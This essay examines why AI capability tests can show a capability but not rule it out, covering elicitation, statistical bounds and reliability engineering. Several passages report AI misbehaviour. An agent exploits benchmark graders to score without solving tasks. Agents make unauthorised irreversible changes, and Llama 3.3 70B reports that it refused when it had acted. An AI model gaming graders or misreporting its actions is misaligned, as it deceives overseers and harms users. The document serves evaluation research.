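# Why capability tests of frontier AI models can show presence but not absence

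## Dijkstra's remark about testing and how it applies to AI capabilities

In a capability test, researchers give an AI model a task, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software or planning a laboratory procedure, and score the result to find out what the model can do. Companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) run these tests before release. Government bodies also run them, including the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests whether models can help with cyberattacks and criminal misuse and whether they can act on their own. Several developers use the results to judge whether a model has reached a threshold, a level of capability at which they promise stronger safeguards. They release models that score below the threshold with lighter safeguards, so they have to rely on a low score as evidence that a model lacks the capability.

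A low score alone is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, because performance depends on how the tester uses the model as well as on the model itself. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual methods: prompts that break a task into parts, tools such as a command line or an internet connection, generating several answers and keeping the best, and using a scaffold, which is a program around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The tester also sets a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write on one task (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The tester may also fine-tune the model, which means training the finished model further on a narrower set of examples or rewards. According to research the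 institute cites, elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

A capability is what someone can get a model to do under some way of using it, whether or not the model tends to do it in ordinary use. A model that fails with one combination of prompt, tools and budget may still succeed with another. Programmers encountered the same asymmetry half a century ago, and the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave the best-known statement of it.

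### Dijkstra's argument

The shortest version of Dijkstra's remark appears in the report on NATO's 1969 software engineering conference in Rome. Tony Hoare had just said it was easy to prove that testing a program exhaustively, or even by sampling, is futile. Alan Perlis disagreed, arguing that a number of properly studied test cases would exhaust the problem and that the difficulty lay in isolating the right ones. Dijkstra replied, "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs."

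In *Structured programming*, a working paper dated August 1969, Dijkstra wrote that one can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence", and concluded that a proof of correctness should depend on the program text alone. The same sentence closes the discussion of reliability in his *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970). In his Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer* (1972), he called testing a very effective way to find bugs but "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence".

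Dijkstra justified his remark about testing with the example of a machine his university had installed. According to its documentation, the machine had circuitry for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Each factor can take 2^27 values, so there are 2^54 possible multiplications, about 18 quadrillion. One multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so testing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. In *On the reliability of programs*, a lecture text, he repeated the calculation at 2^14 multiplications a second and arrived at 30,000 years.

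All of those multiplications need to be correct, even though, as Dijkstra granted, the machine will perform only a negligible fraction of them in its lifetime. Nobody knows in advance which ones it will perform, and a programmer who writes "the product" of two variables relies on all of them. The risk of error also grows with the number of components in a program. If a program has N components and each is correct with probability p, the chance that the whole program is correct is roughly p^N. With a thousand components at 99% each, that chance is about 4 in 100,000.

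A tester who treats the mechanism as a black box, and so sees just its inputs and outputs, can sample only a tiny share of the cases and may miss whole classes of critical ones. This part of the argument applies best to AI. A random sample can put an upper bound on the multiplier's error rate across all pairs, but it gives little assurance that there is no small class of pairs on which it always errs, and those may be the pairs someone needs.

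The remark is too strong if taken literally. As *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, running a function on every member of a finite set of inputs can prove that it works on them. The multiplier could be tested this way, but it would take 10,000 years. Dijkstra had established that exhaustive testing is impractical for nearly anything worth testing, and that partial testing of a black box cannot replace it.

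Dijkstra's remedy was to study the internal structure of a mechanism. Someone who does this can argue that if certain cases work, all the others must work too, which covers the cases nobody has time to run. He advised programmers to ask first what a convincing proof would look like and then write a program to fit it, rather than write the program and prove it correct afterwards. No one can do this for a trained neural network, because training adjusts a vast number of numerical parameters until the outputs score well, and no programmer designs a structure that a proof could follow. Zerilli reports in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that the operations of deep networks are widely agreed to be inscrutable, so testers have to treat the networks as black boxes, which Dijkstra refused to do with programs.

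### The same point about language models

In June 2020 the independent writer Gwern Branwen began experimenting with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had just opened to selected users. GPT-3 continued whatever text a user gave it, and Branwen spent weeks getting it to produce poems, parodies and dialogues. On 17 July he reminded other users: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling means having the model generate text, with each token chosen partly at random. Branwen wrote that the prompt and the sampling settings mattered a lot. He reported that in the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 had "failed" him, he later found a combination that worked, and he considered those failures his own.

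Many results from that period support him. GPT-3 did arithmetic far better when users put commas in long numbers, because of how it splits text into tokens. When the prompt led it through the intermediate steps, it solved some mathematical problems that it had failed when asked for the answer immediately. On Word in Context, a benchmark that tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3's published result was below chance, but a better prompt raised its score above 70%.

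Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, critics of the technology, looked for questions that GPT-3 would get wrong. They tested it through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for storytelling and gave players little control over the settings. Douglas Summers-Stay then gave GPT-3 itself the questions that the game's version had failed, and it solved half of them.

Some failures persist even with a better prompt. On a parity task (deciding whether a count is odd or even), Branwen found that GPT-3 put almost exactly equal probability on the two answers however many examples he added. This is better evidence of a missing skill than a wrong answer would be, because adding examples did not change the result. But he varied only the examples in the prompt, and written-out reasoning or fine-tuning might have worked.

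### What "incapable" has to mean

A definition makes the asymmetry exact. Fix a model M, a task C, a success rate r (say 50%) and an amount of effort B, which covers money, computing power, working time and skill. Then M has capability C at effort B if there is some elicitation procedure e such that

cost(e) ≤ B, and M succeeds at C under e with probability at least r.

One working procedure is enough to show that a model has a capability. The tester doesn't need to have searched well or to know why the procedure worked. To claim that the model lacks the capability, the tester has to claim that every procedure e with cost(e) ≤ B has a probability of success below r. A test tries only a few of these procedures, perhaps a dozen prompts and two scaffolds.

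Someone testing an AI model faces the same problem as Dijkstra, but has to choose among elicitation procedures instead of pairs of factors, and there are far more of them. GPT-3 had a vocabulary of about 51,000 tokens, which allows about 10^47 different ten-token prompts, compared with about 10^16 multiplications. Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, but the count also leaves out longer prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning. Unlike the multiplier, a model can also fail on a prompt once and succeed on the same prompt the next time by chance, so judging even a single procedure takes repeated runs.

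Published definitions differ over which procedures count. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives a definition close to the one above, in which a model is capable of a task if its probability of success exceeds a set level within a computing budget. This condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt philosophers' long-standing conditional analysis of human abilities. They say a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried", and they define that word precisely for language models. They identify the model with its core function, which takes a list of tokens and returns a score for each possible next token. They treat tokenization, the sampling method and the scaffold as background conditions. This fits the definition above, where M stays fixed while e varies.

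Fine-tuning is hard to classify as a way of eliciting capabilities because it changes the model's parameters. Harding and Sharadin distinguish models by their architecture and parameters, so strictly a fine-tuned model is a different model, and its successes don't count as the original's. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It calls a capability "latent" if prompting or steering (pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction) brings it out, and "absent" if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. A skill that an afternoon of fine-tuning would supply therefore counts as absent. This convention may be right for studying how models learn, but it is wrong for judging danger if the people one worries about can fine-tune the model. For that purpose, fine-tuning should count as an elicitation procedure.

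"Incapable" is meaningful only relative to a limit on the effort B. If effort were unlimited, the procedures would include retraining the network from scratch or writing a scaffold that already contains the solution, and almost no model would be incapable of anything. Even if nobody can get a model to write a working exploit with a $1,000 budget, it may write one with a budget of $100,000.

A sum of money is not enough either, because the same procedure costs different people different amounts. A specialist may build a scaffold in an afternoon that a novice could not build in a year. The AI Security Institute notes that malicious actors vary in their skill at elicitation, the subject knowledge they need to write good prompts and judge the answers, and their access to computing power. Users who know the subject can also make up for what the model lacks. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what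 a model can do from what a user can do with it. For example, inexperienced programmers might create malware with the help of a model that could not create it alone.

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, turns this into a rule for testers. The people trying to elicit a capability stand in for an adversary, and their failure is informative to the extent that they are at least as capable as that adversary. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all lone-wolf terrorists put together and has more skilled members, so it can stand in for them, but no team can stand in for "the entirety of the ML research community".

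The claim "Model M cannot do C" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who is trying, with how much money and time, and how often M must succeed. A complete version would be "Nobody with a graduate degree in the subject, $10,000 and a month to spend would get M to do C half the time." This claim may be false, and testers may lack the evidence to support it, but it is clear what would refute it.

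Researchers commonly publish capability claims that leave out important test conditions. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 publications from 2022 to early 2026 that evaluate language models. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" as a category and not about the models tested. Some reasoning models let users switch off the extended reasoning they can do before answering, but only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed which setting the researchers had used. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a capability claim without its elicitation setup is really a claim about a testing configuration. They did not rerun any of the experiments, so it is unknown how many of the negative findings a stronger setup would overturn.

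### Where the comparison with bugs breaks down

A bug is a departure from a specification. The multiplier's documentation defined which inputs it should accept, and arithmetic determined the correct output for each, so Dijkstra could count the cases and recognise an error if one occurred. Nobody writes such a specification for a trained model's capabilities. Developers choose the training data and rewards, then find out what the model can do. Testers have to guess which capabilities to look for and invent a task and a standard of success for each.

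A poor choice of task can undermine a test before any elicitation begins. Harding and Sharadin imagine testing whether a man named Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. If the examiners show him only vases from the Yuan dynasty, his answers are evidence of that ability only to the extent that the two kinds of vase are alike. Testers of dangerous capabilities often face the same problem because they cannot run the dangerous task itself and use a safer or simpler proxy task. The proxy may be too narrow, and people outside the laboratory may find an approach that the testers never tried. For these reasons, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats test results as lower bounds, so safeguards have to cover more than the demonstrated capabilities, by an unknown margin. It is disputed whether testers can ever argue for an upper bound as well.

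The other difference is that all 2^54 multiplications were available to test on the day the machine arrived, while people keep inventing new elicitation procedures. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Elicitation Game* that in numerous cases people have drawn previously latent capabilities out of models, sometimes long after the initial release. They did so by applying new methods to unchanged models. When testers say that no procedure within a budget elicits a capability, they are therefore either including procedures that nobody has invented yet or speaking only about the methods available at the time. Existing procedures also become easier to use. Once a laboratory publishes a scaffold that took months to build, anyone can copy it in an hour, which brings a procedure that was far outside a novice's budget within it.

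A finding of incapability must therefore specify a date as well as a budget and a person. Redwood Research proposes that developers treat the conditions of use as fixed for a limited period, test against those conditions, and test again as scaffolding and training methods improve. This works as long as the model stays on the developer's secure servers, because the developer can still restrict it after a bad result. A developer that has published the model's parameters can retest just as often, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

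## What a successful test proves

A computer-checked mathematical proof is about the clearest success an AI model can achieve in a test. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. No grader has to judge whether the argument is convincing. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in this form. According to the theorem, the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Andrew Wiles published the first proof, which was 129 pages long, in 1995. Dozens of copies of Anthropic's model Claude, working in parallel, wrote the 13 million lines of the Lean version in 11 days.

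Even with Lean, someone has to confirm that the computer checked the right thing. The agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform that splits a large proof into small statements and checks each one separately, so marking a statement "proved" did not verify the proof as a whole. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the team then rebuilt all 29,511 theorems as a single project, which would have failed if any proof had contained a gap or an extra axiom. A separate tool confirmed that the final statement matched a reference version, and a second, independently written kernel accepted the whole proof. The intermediate results need more caution because the agents proved well-known theorems of Barry Mazur, Kenneth Ribet and others only in the special cases they needed. The project's documentation warns readers not to cite these results as the general theorems.

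Lean would accept the same 13 million lines from anyone, though. Its check doesn't establish who found the proof, how many attempts failed first, or how much help the author had. What the proof shows about Claude depends on all of these. Most capability tests have weaker checks than Lean, so the result itself may be wrong.

### Ways a success can mislead

A model that passes a test may have seen the answer in training. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, tests whether models can fix bugs in open-source software, which many AI developers also use as training data. In February 2026, OpenAI explained that it had stopped using the benchmark because every frontier model it tested could, for certain tasks, reproduce either the original human-written fix or details of the problem statement word for word. Models that had seen a problem were also more likely to pass, because some tests depend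 on details the problem statement leaves out.

A model can guess the right answer to a short question. GPT-3 showed no sign of being able to do Branwen's parity task, but a tester who gave it the task once would have recorded a success about half the time. With ten questions, the chance of a perfect score would have been about 1 in 1,000. Luck is not a plausible explanation for a long correct answer, such as 13 million lines of Lean.

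When a program grades the answers, a model can score by exploiting the program. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent built to do this on eight benchmarks. The agent scored 100% on six of them, about 98% on another and 73% on the last, without solving a single task. This shows that the benchmarks can be exploited, but finding out whether an ordinary model exploited them requires looking at how it got its score. Tests can also reject working solutions. OpenAI audited 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified, choosing problems that models often failed, and found this flaw in at least 59.4% of the problems it audited.

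### Whose capability the Fermat proof shows

Human help is harder to assess, because nearly every test includes some. In the Fermat run, people wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, occasionally set priorities, for example by telling the agents to get Mazur's theorem done soon. But the agents had a lot to build on, since they followed a published, simplified version of Wiles's proof, used Mathlib (the main community library of Lean proofs) and adapted 106 files from two human projects.

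The most important human contribution was probably Prove2Me, a platform that Peng's group at Columbia University had built. Claude's early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, which kept a graph of how the statements depended on one another and showed them what to prove next. Peng's laboratory credits the platform with making the proof possible (DAPLab, 2026).

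Anthropic later took some of this help away. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a second run in which 1,000 agents, coordinating through a shared database, reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher to steer them. But Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it), a one-sentence sketch of the route, the definitions they needed and 47 lemmas already proved in the first run. The opening summary of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the models, saying they "formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours". The run doesn't show how far they would have got without the milestones and lemmas. It also used a newer model, so it can't show whether the first run needed Prove2Me.

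By the definition given earlier, Claude has the capability, at an effort that includes Prove2Me, about six billion tokens of output, and some of a researcher's attention. Harding and Sharadin would agree if the scaffold were ordinary, but they think especially complex scaffolding creates a new model. Dozens of agents sharing a dependency graph might be complex enough to do that.

If the question is what other people could do with Claude, it matters more whether they can get the rest of the system. Prove2Me is an open platform. In a small experiment, Anthropic's researchers used it with three personal Claude subscriptions, and the agents formalised another major result, Vinogradov's three primes theorem, in three days. But a success that depended on help only the tester can supply, such as 47 ready-made lemmas, is poor evidence that someone without that help would succeed.

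### METR's checks against overestimation

METR, a research organisation, has written guidelines for testers that cover false successes as well as false failures. If a model seems to have memorised a task, the tester should collect specific evidence before excluding the score. This evidence could be long verbatim passages from an existing solution, a program that worked on the first try when the task should have taken rounds of testing and debugging, or a high score from an agent that reasoned badly. To find it, a tester usually has to read the transcript, the record of what the model wrote and did.

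Score patterns help testers decide which transcripts to read. The success rate should fall from near 100% on the easiest tasks to near zero on the hardest, so successes on very hard tasks may mean that a lucky guess is enough to pass. Scores that vary a lot between runs of the same task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, are another warning sign. If a model does much better on one task than on others of similar difficulty, the task may be faulty or easier than it looks. Under the guidelines, however, a surprisingly high score is not sufficient evidence of memorisation.

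In March 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, meaning that it succeeded half the time on tasks that take a human that long. The estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out publicly available tasks. METR concluded that the scores were probably legitimate, even though the drop looks like contamination from training on public tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and Opus 4.6 did well on similar tasks elsewhere. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of public tasks in AI research, including one on which the previous model had always failed and Opus 4.6 always succeeded, and METR also concluded that a few tasks can change the estimate a lot.

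METR's guidelines make it harder to discard a success than a failure. Testers may repair and rerun an attempt that failed for a trivial reason, or count it as a success. After a suspicious success, they should alter the task only if the code has a clear bug or if people who retry the task find it significantly easier than before. Without this limit, a developer that wanted a low score could dismiss successes as flukes. METR described these recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them.

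### Once, reliably, and on the real task

A success that survives such checks shows that the model did the task once, under the conditions of the test. It does not directly show that the model does the task reliably or that it could do the real task that the test stands in for, though people often infer both.

Under the earlier definition, a procedure has to work with probability at least r, and one success is weak evidence that it does. A model with a 5% success rate passes a single attempt one time in twenty, so one pass rules out only rates below 5% at the usual 95% confidence. Eight passes out of eight rule out rates below about 69%, and ruling out rates below 90% takes 29 passes in a row. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* separates tasks on which success is practically impossible from those on which it is reliable, with a high-variance region in between. A tester can't tell from a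 single success whether a task belongs in that region or among the reliable ones. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern across groups of similar tasks, which no single result can establish.

METR's figures show how much the required reliability matters. It estimates the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person time t as

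p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% time horizon and β controls how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. For Opus 4.6, h was about 12 hours, but the 80% time horizon was only a little over one hour. Extending the same curve to 99% gives a task length of less than a minute. I wouldn't put much weight on that last figure, because the fit is very sensitive to occasional failures on easy tasks. Other reasonable curves shorten the 50% horizon by up to 35% and lengthen the 80% horizon by up to 100%, which still leaves a gap of about threefold.

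Some uses don't require reliability. Harding and Sharadin point out that for a harmful capability, such as producing hate speech, people may be concerned if the model does it in even one situation. An attacker who can recognise a success can throw away the failures and try again.

The inference from a proxy to the real task is usually the weakest of the three. The Fermat agents translated a known proof into Lean, which is a different task from finding a new one. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The agents also didn't write the kind of code that mathematicians want to maintain. According to Claude's own assessment, which Anthropic published with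 the proof, the files would fail most of Mathlib's mechanical entry rules, and roughly two in five of their theorem statements repeat another word for word. After one update to Lean and Mathlib, 19% of the proof files needed individual repair. Finding out whether Claude could extend Mathlib would require a different test.

### Harding and Sharadin's account of capability

Harding and Sharadin consider when a success counts as evidence of a capability. They imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM could produce any answer a real model could, including the correct ones. With GPT-3's vocabulary, it would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10^47 attempts. If one success were enough, UNIFORM would be capable of almost everything, so they require success across a range of cases. Occasional success is weak evidence of a capability,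 and the evidence gets stronger as success becomes more reliable.

A model can succeed reliably on a test because a shortcut happens to give the right answers. BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using rules of thumb such as answering yes whenever the two shared enough words. When researchers wrote examples on which these rules gave the wrong answer, its performance fell.

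Harding and Sharadin therefore add a requirement that the model be "trying", meaning that its output is best explained as being directed at the task. This doesn't assume that the model has intentions. A model has a capability if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. A tester can check whether a model is trying by changing the input. If it is, its answer should change when the new input differs in a way that matters to the task, and otherwise stay the same. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but it stays at 57 when the user changes 23 to 24, so the model was not adding. The tester discards such answers and measures how often the model succeeds on the rest.

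Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that this test has limits. In translation, any change to the input may be relevant. It can also be unclear how far to reword a question before it stops testing memory. They expect some cases to require looking inside the model.

Harding and Sharadin's condition can also be too strict for assessing danger. A model that recites a working exploit from its training data may lack the general ability to write exploits, but the exploit still works. They allow for this by recognising abilities specific to one setting. Kevin, their imaginary examiner of vases, could do useful work for an auctioneer who showed him only vases he had memorised. Similarly, a model that has only memorised exploits could help an attacker who needs one of them.

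Capability tests have the same asymmetry that Dijkstra noted in software testing, which can show the presence of bugs but not their absence. Reliable success under one set of background conditions establishes a capability, while failure under several does not rule it out. Anyone who doubts a positive result can read the transcript, check the output and see what help the model received. If critics later discover a kind of fault that nobody had thought of, they can go back and look for it in that run. A negative conclusion also covers runs that nobody has tried, which have no transcripts to check.

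## What a series of failures shows, in numbers

Suppose a tester gives a model the same task 300 times, with the same prompt and tools, and it fails every time. Its success rate may still be above zero, but it is unlikely to be high, because then one of the attempts would probably have worked. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the success rate is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

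(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3 and, for small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. For 300 failures, the rule gives a limit of 1%. The exact formula is better below about 30 attempts. After five failures, it gives a limit of 45%, while the rule of three gives 60%.

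The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, at least 95% of series of this length would contain a success. It is not the probability that this model's success rate is below 1%. That probability also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

### Attackers who can try again

At a success rate of 1%, someone who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^300). Because of how the limit is defined, a tester who has seen n failures still can't rule out a 95% chance that the model would succeed at least once in another n attempts.

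To keep an attacker with m attempts below a 1% chance of success, the tester needs evidence that (1 − p)^m is at least 0.99. Combining this with the condition (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

n = m × ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298m,

or about 300 failures for every attempt the attacker can make. An attacker with 100 attempts therefore calls for 30,000 failures. If a run costs $10, the attacker spends $1,000 and the tester $300,000.

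Researchers who study repeated attempts report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The usual way of estimating it comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced the code-writing model Codex. For independent attempts, pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model with a pass@1 of 1% has a pass@300 of 95%. In practice nobody knows p, and putting the observed success rate in its place gives answers that are too low on average. The Codex paper instead has the tester run n attempts, count the c successes and calculate

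pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all failures. With one success in ten attempts, this formula gives a pass@5 of 50%, while the simpler one gives 41%. As *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out, the estimate needs independent attempts and an n that is reasonably large relative to k.

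Both formulas give zero when every attempt has failed (c = 0), so neither helps in that case. After 300 failures, the estimated pass@300 is 0%, but its 95% upper limit is 95%. A published pass@k of zero means little without the number of attempts beside it.

Many tests of AI agents use only a handful of runs per task. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) measured how much a single run can miss. It tested nine models on 20 office tasks, such as handling customer-service cases, in 2,128 runs. After each run, a program compared the database with its starting state to find damage, defined as irreversible changes that the task had not authorised. No model did damage on every run of any task, and the highest count was 12 of 16 runs. Among 13 pairs of a model and a task that sometimes led to damage, a single run showed no damage 80% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 did damage on one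 task, in 5 of 32 runs. An auditor who ran that task once would miss the problem 84% of the time, and would need about 18 runs to cut that chance below 5%.

The 80% figure comes from the models that Khurdi used to calibrate the tasks. Three models that Khurdi had held back gave 57.5%, but on only five pairs, fewer than the eight that the study's plan required. Khurdi also designed the tasks so that damage would be neither very rare nor certain, so the results don't show how common intermittent damage is in ordinary work. The results concern what agents tend to do, not what someone can get them to do, but the chance of missing an intermittent event is calculated the same way in both cases.

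### What reliability engineers could certify

Engineers who wanted to certify aircraft software in the early 1990s had the same problem. They needed evidence that the software would almost never fail in flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) took a typical requirement, a failure probability of 10^-9 over a ten-hour mission, which is one failure in about 10^10 hours. On average, a single copy would run for 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years to produce one failure.

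Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, examined two shortcuts. The first was to fix each bug as it appeared and extrapolate the falling failure rate. For a program from an earlier experiment, the trend reached the required level after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years. The second was to have separate teams write three versions of the program and take a majority vote. If each version fails independently once in a million executions, at least two of the three fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

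Testing can't establish independence at these levels either. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they should fail together about once in 10^10 hours. If they instead failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and the engineers might take this as confirmation of independence.

The amount of testing needed depends on how often the system will be used. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs the 1.14 million years of testing, but one that receives one input a month needs 16 days. For AI models, the corresponding quantity is m, the number of attempts an attacker can make. A developer that could reliably limit an attacker to ten attempts would need a series of about 3,000 failures, which is feasible for short tasks. Attackers who can open new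 accounts or run their own copy of a model are much harder to limit.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which updates a prior belief on the evidence. If an observer begins with no opinion about the failure rate, and the system has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t), so it has an even chance of running for as long again. For a model that has failed n times, the same reasoning gives a chance of about m/(n + m) that at least one of the next m attempts succeeds. Keeping this chance to 1% takes 99 past failures for each future attempt, which is still a lot, though only about a third of what the rule of three requires.

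An observer who wants to draw a much stronger conclusion than a test supports must already believe most of it before testing. For example, an observer who is prepared to test a system for only a thousand hours, but wants to conclude that its median time to failure is a million hours, essentially has to believe the million-hour figure from the start. A good track record also adds limited evidence. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, someone without a prior opinion should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). By the same formula, a developer whose last ten findings of incapability had all held up could claim, from that record alone, a probability of about 92% that the eleventh would hold up too, and only if the new model resembled the old ones.

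Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and denied that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can certify. Faster computers had by then made very long tests feasible, so the doubt shifted to the test equipment and to the "oracle", the mechanism that decides whether each output is correct. Khurdi gives an example in which a grader who read only the transcripts would have failed as an oracle. In 12 of 16 runs of one task, Llama 3.3 70B made a change that needed prior approval but reported that it had refused. The grader would have recorded all 12 as safe refusals.

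### What the limit applies to

The rule of three assumes that the tester repeats one task with one procedure and that the runs are independent. Real test series often don't meet these conditions. For example, 300 failures may consist of ten attempts at each of 30 tasks. The 1% limit then applies to the average success rate across the 30 tasks, and the limit for any single task, based on its ten failures, is 26%.

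The result is weaker still when extended to other tasks of the same kind, because ten attempts at one task are less informative than one attempt at each of ten tasks. Khurdi cites a pilot study for the benchmark ClawsBench in which differences between tasks accounted for about half of the variation in scores. If successes clustered by task that strongly, a standard correction would reduce the 300 attempts to the equivalent of about 56 independent ones, and the limit would rise to about 5%. These figures are rough because the pilot used graded scores, while the rule of three applies to plain success or failure.

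Attempts are also not independent if they fail for a shared reason. If the command line in the test environment returns no output, all 300 attempts may fail, and together they provide about as much evidence as one failed attempt. The same is true when a token budget ends every run before the model could have finished.

The most serious restriction is that the p in the formula is the success rate of one elicitation procedure, and no number of failures with that procedure sets an upper limit on the success rate of another. More runs of GPT-3 on Word in Context with the published prompt would have measured its low score more precisely, but would not have shown how well it could do with a better prompt. A claim that a model can't do a task has to cover those other procedures too.

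A tester can widen the claim somewhat by drawing prompts at random from a large collection, so that the limit applies to the average success rate over that collection. But an attacker can look for the best prompt and use it repeatedly, and so may succeed most of the time even when the average is very low.

### Estimating events that have not happened yet

Failed runs can differ from one another, and a count of failures leaves out the information in those differences. Ecologists use this kind of information when they survey a forest. If many species in their sample appear only once, they have probably missed many others. They can estimate the chance that the next specimen belongs to a new species with the Good–Turing estimate, which is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of specimens in the sample.

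Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the estimate to fuzzing, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Here a species is a path an input takes through the program. After 12 hours on a library that reads images, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs without a crash, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore 447 divided by 63.6 million, or 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was below 1 in a million. A first crash would count as a new path, so this is also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash. Böhme quotes Dijkstra's remark and replies that testing can show the absence of bugs with a certain likelihood, which testers can estimate.

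I think this reply is right but narrower than it sounds. As Böhme notes, every such claim holds only for inputs that the fuzzer is capable of generating, which is the same restriction as the one on elicitation procedures. The estimate can also be far more precise than any guarantee behind it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a theorem of McAllester and Ortiz: with N independent samples, the estimate lies within

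1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/N)

of the true value with probability at least 1 − γ. At 95% confidence, the margin for 300 samples is 30 percentage points. For 63.6 million samples it is 0.06%, about 90 times the estimate itself. This is a worst case, and Böhme found the estimator reasonably accurate in tests on six programs. But if all 300 runs of a capability test fail in the same way, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, and the tester is back to the rule of three.

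Testers who check such a bound repeatedly and stop once it looks low enough will be wrong more often than its stated error rate. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, derived a bound that remains valid whenever the tester stops. They tried it on about 5,000 recorded sessions of coding agents, in which they distinguished 538 kinds of failure. They needed an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that the next one had less than a 10% chance of showing a new kind of failure. They also point out that no sampling method can bound the expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

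Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) addressed the problem of the best prompt among many in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A prompt that has failed once might produce the harmful answer one time in a hundred or one time in a billion, and recording only success or failure doesn't show which. They call the probability of that answer the prompt's elicitation probability. In most of their experiments, they calculated it from the probabilities the model assigns to each token, so they did not have to sample responses until the answer appeared.

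For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, a helpful-only model (one trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones) wrote 100,000 prompts asking how to make it. The researchers calculated how likely several Claude models were to answer each prompt with a particular sentence of instructions. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to try to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

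The prediction uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Let p be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. The theory suggests that the score −ln(−ln p) should rise linearly with ln n when n is large. Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten highest-scoring prompts in each sample and extended it to the larger number of prompts.

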